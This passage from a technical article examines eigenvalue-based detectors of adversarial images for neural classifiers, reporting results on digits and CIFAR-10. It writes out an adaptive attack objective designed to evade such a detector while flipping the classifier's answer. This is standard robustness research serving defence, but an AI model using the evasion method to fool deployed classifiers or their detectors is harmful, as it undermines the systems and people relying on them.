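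Martin and Elster tested the scores on 400 digits, which they attacked using ten gradient-sign steps with momentum and a perturbation limit of 0.1. The attack reduced the network's accuracy from 98.5% to 52.5%. The AUC was 94% for the trace, 92% for the quadratic form and 93% for its rescaled version. Every perturbed image counted as a fooling input, even if it failed to change the network's answer, which probably made detection harder. They found the separation less clear on CIFAR-10.

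This detector also responds to uncertainty. To save time, Martin and Elster sometimes reduce the output to two classes, the predicted one and everything else. If the predicted class has probability p, the rescaled score then equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)) with respect to the weights. The same factor p(1 − p) makes λ1 large near a tie.

### Attackers who know about the detector

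A detector's success against existing attacks is weak evidence that it will catch attacks designed to avoid it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten detectors by including them in the attacker's objective. Zhao and colleagues cite this work and acknowledge that changing the objective can bypass earlier detectors, including the one from which they took the two older features in their comparison.

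Their own tests nevertheless used attacks that took no account of the eigenvalues. So did Martin and Elster's digit test, whose attack aimed only to raise the loss. An adaptive attack on Zhao and colleagues' detector could minimise

‖η‖² + a · gap(x+η) + b Σᵢ (log λᵢ(x+η) − log λᵢ(x))²

The gap is how far the correct class's logit exceeds the highest other logit, or zero once a wrong class has the highest logit. The last term keeps the positive eigenvalues close to those of the original image, and a and b set the importance of each aim. Although the random forest has no useful gradient, the attacker can use software to differentiate the eigenvalues instead.

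In logistic regression, such an attack is simple. If an image starts with a probability of 0.99 for the correct class, moving it a distance of 4.60/‖w‖ towards the wrong class makes the two classes equally likely. λ1 is highest at this point, so the image looks most suspicious there. Moving the image the same distance again gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99. By symmetry, G is then the same as at the start, so no detector based on G's eigenvalues can tell the two images apart.

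The detector makes the attack harder here because it can force the perturbation to be up to twice as long. That could matter for a network that already withstands most perturbations within the permitted size. But an ordinary network's nearest tie is often well within that limit, which may leave ample room for the longer perturbation.
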